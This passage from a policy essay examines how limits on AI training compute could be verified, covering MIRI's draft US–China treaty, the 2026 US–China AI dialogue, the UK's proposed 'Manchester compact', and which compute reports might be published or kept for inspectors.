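The November 2025 draft combines nearly all these methods. It is a model treaty between the United States, China and any other countries willing to join. Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The draft limits training to only 10^24 FLOP, so the checks have to be much more sensitive than any existing law requires.

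Before starting a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a country would have to report it to a technical body and provide an estimate of the number of operations, along with all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The technical body could ask for intermediate versions of the model and order a pause in training. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

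Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters, including chip serial numbers where available, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

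The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. Under the draft's optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could do some unsupervised training but would find it impractical to reach the banned level.

Inspectors at declared sites could use cameras, measure power and network use, check workload logs and rerun workloads. They could also require slow connections between chips, which generally leave enough capacity to answer users but not to train a large model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

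The checks would get harder every year if training methods kept improving. If the methods improved threefold each year, as the draft assumes, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, although they call research bans "normally a bad idea".

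They list other drawbacks too. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose sensitive information. They also accept that governments could abuse the controls, but think unrestricted development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

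The fear of leaks seems well founded, since a developer would have to show its code and data to a rival government. Reporting under the draft would also be about as private as under the arrangements it might replace. The technical body would receive the reports and share information with Washington and Beijing, but the articles on training and chips do not require anyone to publish the reports.

### The US–China dialogue

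Washington and Beijing have agreed to far less. They discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, Stan reports. In September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" but do not mention compute or inspections. Four days later, President Trump explained his reluctance to go further, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

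The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In its summary, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

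The evidence for the dialogue consists of short official statements and one minister's account. Its proceedings are private, and the public accounts describe no limits on compute or training pace. The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

As a modest first step, each government could give the other a list of its largest AI data centres. Each could check the other's list with its own satellites, as it does with missile sites, without either having to let anyone inside. Exchanging lists would not slow training, but a later agreement to slow it would need them.

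A full list of China's chips might reveal some that had reached the country in violation of American export controls. China would have reason to leave those chips out unless Washington promised not to use the list for enforcement.

Workload logs could also help with the incident channel. Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power network. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. A log that the company could not have altered would be better evidence than an assurance by phone. The two governments would first have to decide what counts as an incident, which their September statements left open.

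### The British proposal

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister since July, told the United Nations in September that Britain would work towards a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). More than 20 mostly European leaders had just called for binding safety measures, without American or Chinese support.

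According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he hoped the G20 countries would sign a "Manchester compact" at their November 2027 summit. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) lists the plan's four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification of safeguards, and getting the benefits of AI while managing its risks. None of them mentions a compute cap or a training pace.

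An evaluator can test a model's safeguards without knowing how many chips the developer used, but only if the evaluator knows that the model exists. Compute reports could show evaluators which large training runs have taken place, including those for models that a company uses only internally.

Britain has some of the necessary expertise in UK AISI, whose budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. tomsmilton's opinion post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* argues that Britain should also invest in verification technology to gain influence. Better tools would help with the technical objections to a compact, but not with Trump's objection to global rules that might constrain AI. He opposed such rules at the November summit, while Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules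 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Burnham said that waiting until the 2027 summit would be too slow.

### Public reports and inspectors' reports

A developer could publish the total training compute of each model at launch without revealing much. Meta published far more than that about Llama 3.1. The size of the largest data centres could be public too, because they are already visible in satellite images. Researchers could then compare the totals with chip sales and power use, and customers and legislators would not have to rely entirely on officials' word that training had slowed.

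Exact dates, chip serial numbers, workload logs and plans for future runs are better shared with inspectors than published. Rivals would learn a lot from a public list of future runs, and antitrust officials might object to it because the companies could use it to coordinate their pace. The list would lose most of its commercial value once the runs were over, so officials could publish it after, say, six months.

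Confidential reports would build more trust between governments than among the public. An inspector who has checked a log against the chips knows more than an outsider with a satellite photograph, but the public would have to trust the inspector. Officials could help by publishing how many sites they inspected, which methods they used, how many discrepancies they found and the size of the largest hidden training run they could have missed, which matters most when inspectors report finding nothing.
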